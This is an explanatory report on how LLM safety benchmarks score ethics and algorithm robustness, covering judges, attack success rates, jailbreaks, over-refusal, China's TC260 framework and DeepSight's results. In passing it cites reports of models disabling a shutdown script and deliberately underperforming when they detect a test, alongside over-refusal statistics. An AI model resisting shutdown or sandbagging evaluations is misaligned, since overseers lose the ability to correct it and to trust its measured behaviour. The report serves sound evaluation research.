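# Ethical Safety and Algorithm-Level Robustness in Language Model Evaluation: Why the Scores Differ

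## How a language model gets a safety score

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a prompt, which is text sent by a person or another program. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. A model that can draft cover letters can also draft racist jokes or fraudulent emails, so developers train their models to decline some requests, and researchers test how well that training works. A safety benchmark is a standard test for this purpose, made up of a set of prompts and a method for scoring the responses.

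In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues counted 144 open safety datasets released between June 2018 and December 2024, 59 of them in 2024 alone. About half of the datasets are handwritten, mostly by the researchers themselves, and very few contain conversations that ordinary users had with a model, so a safety score mostly describes how a model handles requests that researchers thought up.

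Larger benchmarks sort their prompts into safety dimensions, which are named groups of risks such as ethics, data, algorithms or a specialist field like medicine. Each dimension has its own score.

### From prompts to a percentage

In *DeepSight*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory that runs a whole evaluation in four stages, without requiring a person to read the responses. The user writes a settings file that names the model and the prompt sets. The toolkit sends every prompt to the model and stores the responses. A judge then labels each response, and a final program turns the labels into rates and writes the report.

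Two rates matter most. The safe rate is the share of test prompts that get a response judged safe. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful response, or, in the formula that Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) give in *The Scales of Justitia*, a survey of safety evaluation:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ total harmful prompts

Suppose a test has 50 harmful prompts and the judge labels 3 of the responses unsafe. The attack success rate is 3 ÷ 50, or 6%, and the safe rate is 47 ÷ 50, or 94%. For the same prompts, responses and judge, the two rates always add up to 100%.

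The subtraction fails if any of those conditions changes. If the test also has 50 harmless prompts, all answered safely, the safe rate over all 100 prompts rises to 97% while the attack success rate stays at 6%. The attack success rate on disguised requests also can't be calculated from the safe rate on plainly worded ones. And a study that counts an attack as successful when any one of many attempts works will report a higher attack success rate for the same model than a study that allows only one attempt.

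Fifty prompts is also a small sample. With 3 unsafe responses out of 50, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 16%. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions, typically without any interval. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and the rest would count a tasteless joke and usable weapon instructions as one failure each.

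Even a single prompt set may mix several abilities. HarmBench, a widely used set, combines blunt harmful requests, harmful requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the results of 81 models on HarmBench and found that one underlying tendency to refuse could not explain which models passed which items. A statistical model with a separate tendency for each kind of request predicted held-out results better than the best single-tendency model (an error of 0.258 against 0.322). So two models with the same HarmBench score may fail on different kinds of request. Three other sets from the same leaderboard had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, too high to tell strong models apart.

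### Who decides what counts as unsafe

The judge can be a person, a rule or another model. People are best at catching sarcasm and context, but they are expensive and disagree with each other. A typical rule checks for stock phrases of apology or refusal and counts any response without one as a successful attack. Judge models can assess meaning quickly, but their labels are hard to explain.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) looked at how 76 papers on red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful output from a model) judged the model's outputs. Specialised classifiers were used in 39 papers, general-purpose models with judging instructions in 35, phrase matching in 14 and human labelling in 13, often in combination. Five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition.

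They then scored the same responses with different judges. Llama-3, an older open model from Meta, answered 520 harmful requests under one type of attack. The first author read all the responses and counted 26 successful attacks, a rate of 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier put the rate at 1.9%, and OpenAI's moderation tool put it at 7.7%. The classifier missed 16 of the 26, nearly all of them responses to requests for misinformation. The moderation tool receives only the response, not the request, and it flagged 32 apparent refusals, mostly refusals to help with bombs or other weapons. For Llama-2, the previous generation, the classifier gave a higher rate than for Llama-3 and the moderation tool gave a lower one. A researcher using the classifier could have concluded that Llama-3 was more robust than Llama-2, and one using the moderation tool could have concluded the opposite, although the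 human labels showed little difference between the two models.

Wan and colleagues tried eight judges on 1,040 responses from two models. All eight gave the same label to 928 of the responses, almost all of them failed attacks. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 successful attacks that the human reader had found, so the judges disagreed on most of the responses that count toward the attack success rate.

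*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much worse result. It compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from attack tests and found that the judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance. On one measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one judge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack. But the human labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals, so the result describes the difficult cases and overstates how often a judge errs across a whole benchmark. It still casts doubt on attack success rates, because each flagged response counts as a success.

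Safety scores differ partly because studies define harm differently. A model that meets a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates has done what the user asked, but nobody would believe the story. Wan and colleagues distinguish complying with the instruction from producing a harmful consequence, and their guideline weighs the two differently by topic. For weapons or hacking, giving the steps counts as harm even if the steps would not work, while fake news has to be plausible. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* instead judged willingness to comply and ignored whether the content was accurate.

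### Direct, adversarial and harmless prompts

A direct prompt states a harmful request plainly. An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, rewords a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack as a transformation that turns a base harmful prompt *P* into a new prompt *P′*. The model responds to *P′*, and the judge decides whether the response fulfils *P*. A direct prompt is the special case in which *P′* is identical to *P*. Researchers can therefore test the same harmful requests both ways and attribute the difference between the two rates to the transformation.

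A model's safety score can depend heavily on how harmful requests are presented. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a set of 11,100 responses covering 100 harmful goals and 11 model configurations, with two rounds of human review. Plain requests drew harmful responses 4.9% of the time. The two weakest attacks succeeded 6.5% and 6.7% of the time, while an attack spread over several turns of conversation reached 35.0% and one form of rewording reached 47.8%. The safe rate therefore ranged from about 95% to 52%, so a score "under attack" means little unless the reader knows which attack it refers to. Most safety datasets use plain requests. Röttger and colleagues found 13 datasets since August 2023 designed specifically around jailbreaks.

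A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a benchmark with only harmful prompts, but Liu and colleagues note that such a model would be useless. A good test therefore also includes harmless prompts, especially ones that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a stuck computer process. Refusing one of these is called over-refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trace part of the problem to the stock refusal sentences in training data, which lead models to react to risky-looking words. When they trained models on the reasons for refusing, without the stock sentences, over-refusal fell and safety stayed about the same.

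It is tempting to assume that a model which refuses too much is at least safe. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, and sorted each response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Four of the models show the spread on OR-Bench, a set built around borderline prompts:

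| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with an unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

The middle column is the more reliable of the two, because the study's two judge models agreed closely on refusals but much less on what was harmful. Even so, Airavata's results are hard to attribute to judge disagreement alone. The model refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe responses to more than a tenth of the harmful ones.

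Many safety benchmarks don't check whether a model is also useful or whether it refuses harmless requests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It lists 24 that score safety alone and only 4 that measure safety and usefulness together or explicitly test for over-refusal.

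### What "ethical" can mean

An ethics score may measure how well a model refuses harmful content, avoids social bias or makes sound moral judgements. A model can be good at any one of these and poor at the others.

Liu and colleagues classify one refusal test of the kind described above under ethics. It consists of 1,850 sensitive technical questions, and the danger is that the model answers with harmful instructions.

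Tests of social bias look for stereotypes or unequal treatment of groups, which can include refusing harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Airavata produced unsafe responses to 9% of toxic prompts about mental disability. An overall refusal rate would not show either problem.

Moral judgement needs a different kind of test. In MoralBench, one of the test sets in the survey by Liu and colleagues, a model states whether it agrees with a moral claim, and then picks the more ethical of two claims. The score depends on how closely its choices match human ones. Some models did well on single claims but struggled with pairs. Tests like this include no harmful requests, so a good score is no evidence that the model would refuse one.

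Ethical safety, or content-level safety, is how reliably a model avoids harmful, biased or socially unacceptable content. It covers refusal and bias but not moral judgement.

### What "robust" can mean

"Robustness" is an even looser term. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) uses one definition to cover robustness to random noise, paraphrase, unfamiliar data and adversarial manipulation. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) separates natural disturbances from adversarial ones. That distinction is useful for safety because an attacker can keep searching until something works, whereas typing errors happen by accident.

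Accidental variation causes failures even when nobody is exploiting a weakness. Liu and colleagues describe a test called ASSERT, in which models judge whether an action is advisable, for example in a medical or household situation. Accuracy differed by up to 11 percentage points between scenarios that meant nearly the same thing.

Factual reliability is another separate matter. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026), on models that process sound, distinguishes hallucination, the usual term for invented content, from robustness. Hallucination concerns whether an output is grounded in its particular input, whereas robustness concerns whether behaviour stays stable as the input varies. A model can therefore be stable and still give the same false answer every time. In HaluEval, a test of whether models recognise invented content, ChatGPT judged text summaries correctly 58.53% of the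 time, with no attacker involved.

Some benchmarks nevertheless combine all of this. Zhang and colleagues include HaluEval and a medical counterpart, MedHallu, among the tests behind their dimension scores. Strictly, algorithm-level robustness is how well a model's safe behaviour holds when someone builds inputs to break it. A benchmark dimension labelled "algorithm safety" may be wider. If it includes invented facts, a model can lose points for being bad at medicine, and better defences against jailbreaks would not win those points back.

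Some evaluations give models high scores for ethical safety and lower scores for algorithm safety. In DeepSight, this was true of every tier of text models. The models may be better at declining plain requests than at withstanding disguised ones, or the ethical safety tests may use easier prompts than the algorithm safety tests. Anyone who wants to shift defence work toward robustness based on these scores needs to know how much each explanation contributes.

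## China's AI Safety Governance Framework and other ways of dividing risk

DeepSight scores text models on six safety dimensions, and the names of five closely resemble headings in China's AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under China's internet regulator, released version 1.0 of the framework in September 2024 and has issued a new version every September since.

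The framework is not binding. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare it to the voluntary guidance of the US standards agency NIST, but they expect China to turn its framework into binding technical standards much faster. Four months after version 1.0 came out, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it.

Officials use a document like this to match risks with countermeasures. They can list the same problem under several headings because each has its own remedy. Benchmark designers who borrow the headings have to decide where each prompt goes, and their decisions change the scores.

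### Version 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists 26 risks. Half are inherent in the technology and half come from its use.

| Part | Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | 6 | See below |
| Inherent | Data | 4 | Unlawful collection, poisoned training data, leaks |
| Inherent | AI systems | 3 | Backdoors in software tools, supply-chain disruption |
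| Use | Cyberspace | 5 | Harmful content, automated cyberattacks |
| Use | Real world | 3 | Failures in transport or medicine, help with crime |
| Use | Cognitive | 2 | Personalised feeds that narrow what people see, propaganda |
| Use | Ethical | 3 | Social discrimination, upheaval in work and family life, loss of control over AI |

The six risks under models and algorithms are:

- Explainability: nobody can trace how a model arrived at an output, which makes errors hard to correct and responsibility hard to assign.
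- Bias: designers' preferences or poor data lead to discriminatory outputs.
- Robustness: performance drops, or decisions go wrong, when conditions change or somebody interferes.
- Theft and tampering: an outsider copies or alters the model's parameters, or plants a backdoor in it.
- Unreliable output: the model presents invented content as fact.
- Adversarial attack: an attacker designs inputs that mislead the model.

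Only robustness and adversarial attack concern whether safe behaviour holds up against hostile inputs. They overlap because TC260's description of robustness already includes malicious interference, so a jailbreak could go under either. Explainability and theft are hard to test by sending prompts and reading the responses. A benchmark that scores this group from responses is therefore likely to measure a mixture of bias, invented facts and resistance to attack, in proportions that depend on its prompt sets.

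Bias is harder to place. It has its own entry under models and algorithms, but biased training data and careless labelling also appear under data, discriminatory content under cyberspace, and systematic discrimination against social groups under ethics. The countermeasures partly explain the repetition. TC260 asks developers to remove discriminatory tendencies through secure development standards under models and algorithms, and to filter training data and check outputs under ethics. Separate entries make sense for a regulator because they cover different points of intervention, but a prompt that tests whether a chatbot stereotypes an ethnic group could count toward either score.

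The ethical group is narrower and odder than its name suggests. TC260 puts producing illegal or damaging text in response to a harmful input under cyberspace risks, and teaching criminal techniques under real-world risks. Under this scheme, reliably refusing to help with fraud is therefore not evidence of a model's ethical safety. The ethical group covers discrimination, the upheaval of the established social order, and the possibility that AI acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. Many AI safety researchers would call that last risk a technical problem.

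### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added a third category of risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, uses the term "derivative risks" for the wider effects of using AI on a large scale, such as job losses, pressure on energy and other resources, the amplification of bias, and threats to education and innovation. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports that this category also includes loss of control, and quotes the new version on the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence after which AI competes with humanity for control.

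The framework therefore put ethics in the same part as unemployment and electricity use. A test of single responses can't measure either of the last two, so any benchmark score named after this part covers much less than its name does.

Version 2.0 also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it operates. Its safety advice followed a system from research to everyday use, whereas version 1.0 had addressed developers, service providers and users separately.

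TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three parts but changes the group that matters most here. Where version 1.0 had a single group for models and algorithms, version 3.0 has two:

- Model safety covers invented content, unreliable safety mechanisms, injection attacks and behaviour that departs from what people intended.
- Algorithm safety covers explainability, bias and robustness.

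The framework no longer classifies invented facts as an algorithm risk. Most jailbreaks have also left that group, since the entry on injection attacks covers inputs that lead a model past its guardrails to illegal output. The robustness entry still mentions malicious inducement, so the overlap from version 1.0 remains, but the overlapping entries are now in different groups. TC260 lists models that did not absorb the safety rules in training under unreliable safety mechanisms, so ordinary failures to refuse count among the inherent risks.

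TC260 still treats AI escaping human control as a derivative risk, but it now also lists related behavior under model safety. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script after a user told them to stop, or deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. TC260 probably made this change because AI systems now act as well as answer questions. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), says the new version concentrates on agents because what they do online can now affect the physical world.

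### The match with DeepSight

Zhang and colleagues published DeepSight in February 2026, between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Their dimension names line up with TC260's headings as follows.

| DeepSight dimension | Closest heading in the framework |
|---|---|
| Model Algorithm Security | Models and algorithms (1.0) |
| Data Security | Data (1.0) |
| Network System & Information Content Security | Cyberspace, where the first entry is information and content safety (1.0) |
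| Reality & Cognitive Security | Real world and cognitive (1.0) |
| Social, Environmental & Ethical Security | Derivative risks (2.0) |
| Security Vertical Domain | No direct counterpart; the nearest is real-world risks in fields such as finance and medicine |

Judging by the names, DeepSight's division probably derives from TC260's. "Reality" and "cognitive" are unusual words for a safety benchmark, and both are headings in the framework. The fifth name points to version 2.0, because the ethical group in version 1.0 contains nothing about the environment. The institutions are also close. Jiang quotes a commentary on version 2.0 by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Zhang and colleagues built DeepSight. Zhang and colleagues could still have taken the names from an intermediate source, such as a Chinese technical standard.

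The wording in DeepSight also supports the inference. Its list of dimensions uses "Model Algorithm Security", while its discussion of results uses "Model Algorithm Safety" for the same thing. Sheehan and Singer point out that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. English-speaking researchers often reserve "security" for protection against deliberate attacks, so a reader who sees "algorithm security" may expect a score for resistance to attackers. A term translated from *anquan* does not necessarily have that narrower meaning.

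The shared category names don't prove that Zhang and colleagues sorted individual risks the way TC260 did. If they did, their algorithm dimension includes invented facts, and the finding that every tier did better on ethics than on algorithms is partly about factual accuracy.

### Sorting by harm and sorting by cause

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) describes TC260's framework as organised by the source of risk, unlike schemes based on harm. This is true of the inherent risks, which TC260 sorts by the part of the technology that fails. But it sorts another part of its list by whether the harm occurs in cyberspace, the real world or people's thinking. A harmful response always has both a cause and an effect, so a biased answer, for example, gets one entry for its cause in the model and another for its effect on society.

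Other schemes keep closer to one principle. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from published research, has seven domains. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) lists them as: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Most of these are harms, though "malicious actors" refers to who causes harm and the last domain to what causes it. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the International AI Safety Report uses only three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

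Chatbot benchmarks tend to classify prompts by type of harm. SALAD-Bench, one of the prompt sets in DeepSight, has 6 domains, including misinformation, malicious use and socioeconomic harm, which are divided into 16 tasks and then 65 categories. The AILuminate benchmark, released in 2024 by the industry consortium MLCommons, has twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy and specialised advice. Neither scheme has a category for robustness, though SALAD-Bench has a separate subset of prompts that its developers strengthened with attack methods.

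Another approach divides risks by whether anyone intends them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from NVIDIA, puts harmful content, bias and invented facts under safety, and attacks and misuse under security. TC260's version 1.0, by contrast, groups invented facts, bias and adversarial attacks together.

Four failures illustrate how much the schemes differ. The placements below follow the schemes' published names and definitions, and list both headings where two fit equally well.

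| Failure | TC260 1.0 | TC260 3.0 | MIT repository | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a drug dose | Models and algorithms | Model safety | Misinformation | Safety |
| A chatbot rates job applicants from one region lower | Models and algorithms, or ethical | Algorithm safety | Discrimination and toxicity | Safety |
| A disguised request obtains instructions for fraud | Models and algorithms, or real world | Model safety, or algorithm safety | Malicious actors, or privacy and security | Security |
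| A model disables the script meant to shut it down | Ethical | Model safety, or derivative | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Safety |

The shutdown case counts as an ethical failure in TC260's 2024 scheme and a model failure in its 2026 scheme. A laboratory that switched from the 2024 headings to the 2026 ones would see its ethics score change even if it tested the same model with the same prompts.

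### How placement changes the score gap

To see how much the division of risk can affect scores, suppose a benchmark has four groups of 100 prompts. The model responds safely to 95 requests for offensive content, 90 prompts that test for bias, 70 jailbreaks, and 60 questions designed to elicit invented facts. The requests for offensive content count as ethics in every division considered here, but the other groups change category.

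| Placement | Ethics | Algorithms | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias under ethics; jailbreaks and invented facts under algorithms | 92.5% | 65.0% | 27.5 points |
| Bias, jailbreaks and invented facts all under algorithms | 95.0% | 73.3% | 21.7 points |
| Bias under algorithms; jailbreaks and invented facts in a separate model dimension | 95.0% | 90.0% | 5.0 points |

Version 1.0 is compatible with either of the top two rows, and the bottom row follows version 3.0. The model's responses are the same in every row.

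A developer who saw the 27.5-point gap might decide to spend the next year on jailbreak defences. Even if the model then resisted all 100 jailbreaks, the algorithm score would rise from 65% to 80%, still 12.5 points below ethics, because the model would get just as many factual questions wrong as before. The 5-point gap is also a poor guide, because a developer relying on it would see little to fix even though three in ten jailbreaks succeeded.

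A dimension score also depends on how many prompts of each kind the developers collected, unless they fix the weights in advance. If the benchmark had 300 questions about facts instead of 100, with the same safe rate, the algorithm score in the top row would fall from 65% to 62.5% even though the model had not changed.

### What a good division needs

Each test item should count in only one dimension. Overlap between dimensions does little harm in a catalogue of risks, but in a benchmark it means that either the same failure is counted twice or whoever loads the data has to choose where to count it.

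The developers also need to publish their rules for placing items, because category names alone don't settle where an item belongs. In version 3.0, for example, a jailbreak could go in either of two places. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* partly meets this need. Its 70 subcategories each have a fixed identifier, a definition and a list of the mechanisms through which the risk arises, so mechanisms are recorded within categories and don't form categories of their own. Even with careful definitions, some items will fit two categories, and those need a priority rule, for example that the harm a successful response would do always decides the dimension. Developers can easily check such rules by asking two people to sort the same prompts separately and counting how often they disagree.

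The type of attack should be recorded separately from the type of harm. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from a company that sells security products, lists attackers' objectives and techniques in one component and 25 categories of harmful content in another, so an attack that draws out hate speech can take a label from each. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* also separates how a benchmark applies pressure from which risks it covers, and finds that both contribute to disagreement between benchmarks. Of its 40 benchmarks, 13 apply pressure through the agent's surroundings and only 4 through the user. For example, two benchmarks could both report on "privacy" but differ in who is attacking and how.

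With separate fields, a benchmark can present its results as a grid, with a row for each harm, a column for each attack, and a column for no attack. Suppose the 100 jailbreaks in the example were disguised versions of the 100 requests for offensive content. The row for offensive content would show 95% without an attack and 70% with one, and the 25-point drop would be the effect of the disguise. Invented facts would have their own row, with 60% in the no-attack column.

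## DeepSight: ethics above algorithms in every tier

DeepSight consists of two programs. DeepSafe tests how models respond to prompts, and DeepScan examines the numerical representations inside a model. The finding about ethics and algorithms comes from DeepSafe, which Zhang and colleagues ran on 14 language models from American, Chinese and French developers. The oldest was OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, and the newest were GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini-3-Flash, from December 2025.

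Some tests measure content risk, meaning harmful or false text in a response, and others measure frontier risk, meaning behaviour such as deception, manipulation and hiding abilities. All six dimension scores come from the content tests.

### The eight prompt sets

Eight datasets supply the dimension scores for language models. A ninth, XSTest, measures over-refusal and counts separately.

| Dataset | What it tests |
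|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | Responses to harmful requests in 65 categories |
| HarmBench | Refusal of requests for help with cybercrime, misinformation, chemical or biological harm and similar |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusal of requests that a responsible model should not fulfil |
| BeaverTails | Responses to harmful questions, from a large collection with human preference labels |
| Flames | Agreement with human values, in Chinese, using handwritten prompts that often hide their intent |
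| Fake Alignment | Whether a model that handles open questions safely also picks the safe option in multiple choice |
| HaluEval | Recognising invented content in answers to general questions |
| MedHallu | Recognising invented content in medical answers |

In HaluEval and MedHallu, a "safe" response is a correct one, so a model could fail many items and still refuse every request for help with a crime.

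### Four tiers

Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by an overall safe rate between 0 and 1 and divided the ranking into four tiers. They named two representative models or model families for each tier, and the other models' tiers follow from the published ranges.

| Tier | Stated range | Models and overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.77 and above | Qwen3-30B-Thinking 0.79, Qwen2.5-72B 0.79, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.77 |
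| Second | 0.74 to 0.76 | GPT-4o 0.76, Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash 0.75, Llama-3.3-70B 0.74 |
| Third | 0.71 to 0.74 | InternLM3-8B 0.74, Mistral-Small-24B 0.72, DeepSeek-R1 0.71 |
| Fourth | Below 0.71 | Kimi-K2-Thinking 0.71, Gemma-3-27B 0.70, Gemini-3-Flash 0.67, GLM-4.5-Air 0.62 |

The boundaries between tiers are loose. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74, which fits both the second and third tiers. Kimi-K2-Thinking represents the fourth tier, although it ranks just above DeepSeek-R1, which represents the third.

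Zhang and colleagues also report that safety rises with a model's general ability, but their ranking only partly supports this. InternLM3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), has the same overall score as GPT-5.2.

The overall score is the plain average of the six dimension scores, which matches the published figures for every model that has both. Each dimension counts equally, however many prompts it contains. This weighting affects the ranking, because if algorithm safety counted double, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would drop to 0.75, level with GPT-4o.

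### The dimension scores

Zhang and colleagues published all six scores for eight of the models, with at least one from each tier.

| Model | Algorithms | Data | Networks and content | Reality and cognition | Ethics | Specialist fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
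| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

All eight models score higher on ethics than on algorithm safety. The gap ranges from 0.12 for GPT-4o and Llama to 0.26 for Claude, and averages 0.17. Zhang and colleagues describe the first tier as precise on ethics, with scores often above 0.85, but still vulnerable on algorithm safety. In the fourth tier, they point to algorithm scores as low as 0.48 (GLM's), which they attribute to weak defence against "structured adversarial instructions". They conclude that future work should consider shifting its focus toward making the underlying algorithms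 more robust.

The table gives reasons to hesitate before following that advice. Data safety and network safety also score higher than algorithms for every model, and their averages are within two points of the ethics average. The dimensions form two clusters, with ethics, data and networks at 0.77 to 0.79 and the other three at 0.62 to 0.69. Comparing only the highest and lowest dimensions makes the contrast look more specific than it is.

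For Qwen3, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM, the second-lowest score, for specialist fields, is within two points of the lowest, for algorithms. GLM got 0.49 in specialist fields and 0.48 on algorithms, so a weakness against adversarial instructions is unlikely to fully explain its algorithm score. A weakness unrelated to attackers, such as poor factual judgement, could lower both scores.

A high tier also does not imply a high algorithm score. Claude, in the first tier, scored 0.62, below both second-tier models and only 0.02 above DeepSeek-R1 in the third. Claude has the widest gap between ethics and algorithm scores of the eight models because its ethics score is the highest and its algorithm score equals the average.

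### Reasoning models and the weakest dimension

Some language models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before they answer. Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models separately.

| Dimension | Reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Data | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Networks and content | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Reality and cognition | 0.63 | 0.61 |
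| Ethics | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Specialist fields | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Overall | 0.71 | 0.73 |

On these averages, algorithm safety is not clearly the weakest dimension. Reality and cognition scores eight points lower among non-reasoning models and the same among reasoning models. Open-source and closed-source models both average 0.65 on algorithms, compared with 0.62 and 0.63 respectively on reality and cognition. Going by the headings in TC260's framework, which the dimension names resemble, reality and cognition would cover physical harm, help with crime, and influence on what people believe. If the lowest-scoring dimension should get the most defence work, the case for reality and cognition is at least as strong as the case for algorithms.

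The averages are hard to reconcile with the table of eight models, though, where reality and cognition averages 0.68. If both are right, the six models without published dimension scores must have averaged about 0.55 on reality and cognition. The overall scores are also inconsistent, because the 14 scores in the ranking have a mean of 0.729, but the averages for open-source and closed-source models are 0.716 and 0.726. An overall mean can't exceed both group means, and rounding is too small to explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues may have calculated the charts from slightly different versions of the results. Either way, a difference of one or two points between dimensions means very little.

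Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models score six points lower on algorithm safety because the extra computation slows their response when they have to intercept a request quickly. But the safe rate doesn't take response time into account. Reasoning models also trail by eight points in specialist fields, while elsewhere they are within two points of the other models. If HaluEval and MedHallu items are mainly in the algorithm and specialist dimensions, and reasoning models are worse at spotting invented content, the averages would show this pattern even if both groups resisted attacks equally well.

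The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because the two groups contain different models, from different developers and of different sizes, rather than the same models with reasoning switched on and off.

### Models that also take images

Zhang and colleagues also tested 13 models that accept images together with text, using five other datasets: VLSBench, MM-SafetyBench, SIUO, MSSBench and Ch3ef. Some of these test combinations of image and text. In SIUO, for example, the image and the text are each harmless alone and dangerous only in combination. In MSSBench, the situation in the picture can make an ordinary request unsafe.

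Overall scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, compared with 0.62 to 0.79 for text. Dimension scores are again available for eight models, listed here from highest tier to lowest.

| Model | Algorithms | Data | Networks and content | Reality and cognition | Ethics | Specialist fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
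| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

In the image results, algorithm safety scores are between 0.54 and 0.60 in the first tier and between 0.31 and 0.37 in the third. Algorithm safety is the lowest score for six of the eight models, which supports the view that something in this dimension is difficult. The image results give weaker support to the finding that models score higher on ethics than on algorithms. The average gap is 9 points, about half the gap for text, and it reverses for GPT-5.2, which scored 0.49 on ethics, its lowest result in any dimension,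 and 0.54 on algorithms.

Zhang and colleagues observe that GPT-5.2 tends to refuse when an image contains socially sensitive material, even if the material is acceptable. If the ethics dimension includes harmless items that a model should answer, these refusals could explain part of GPT-5.2's low score.

Claude and Gemini-3-Flash appear in both tables. Claude's ethics score is 31 points lower with images than with text (0.57 versus 0.88), and Gemini's is 21 points lower. Both models score 13 points lower on algorithms with images. The prompts also differ, so the image format may not explain all of the drop. Still, the text results don't prove that ethical safety is nearly finished.

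Scores in specialist fields moved the other way. This dimension is among the three weaker ones for text, but with images it is the strongest for every model, and Claude's score rises from 0.63 to 0.80. None of the image datasets is a medical fact test like MedHallu, which fits the idea that MedHallu lowers the text scores in specialist fields, though the image prompts could also be easier.

For the same reason, invented facts alone probably don't explain the algorithm scores. The image evaluation doesn't use HaluEval or MedHallu, yet algorithm safety is still low there, so the image prompts in that dimension must be hard for other reasons.

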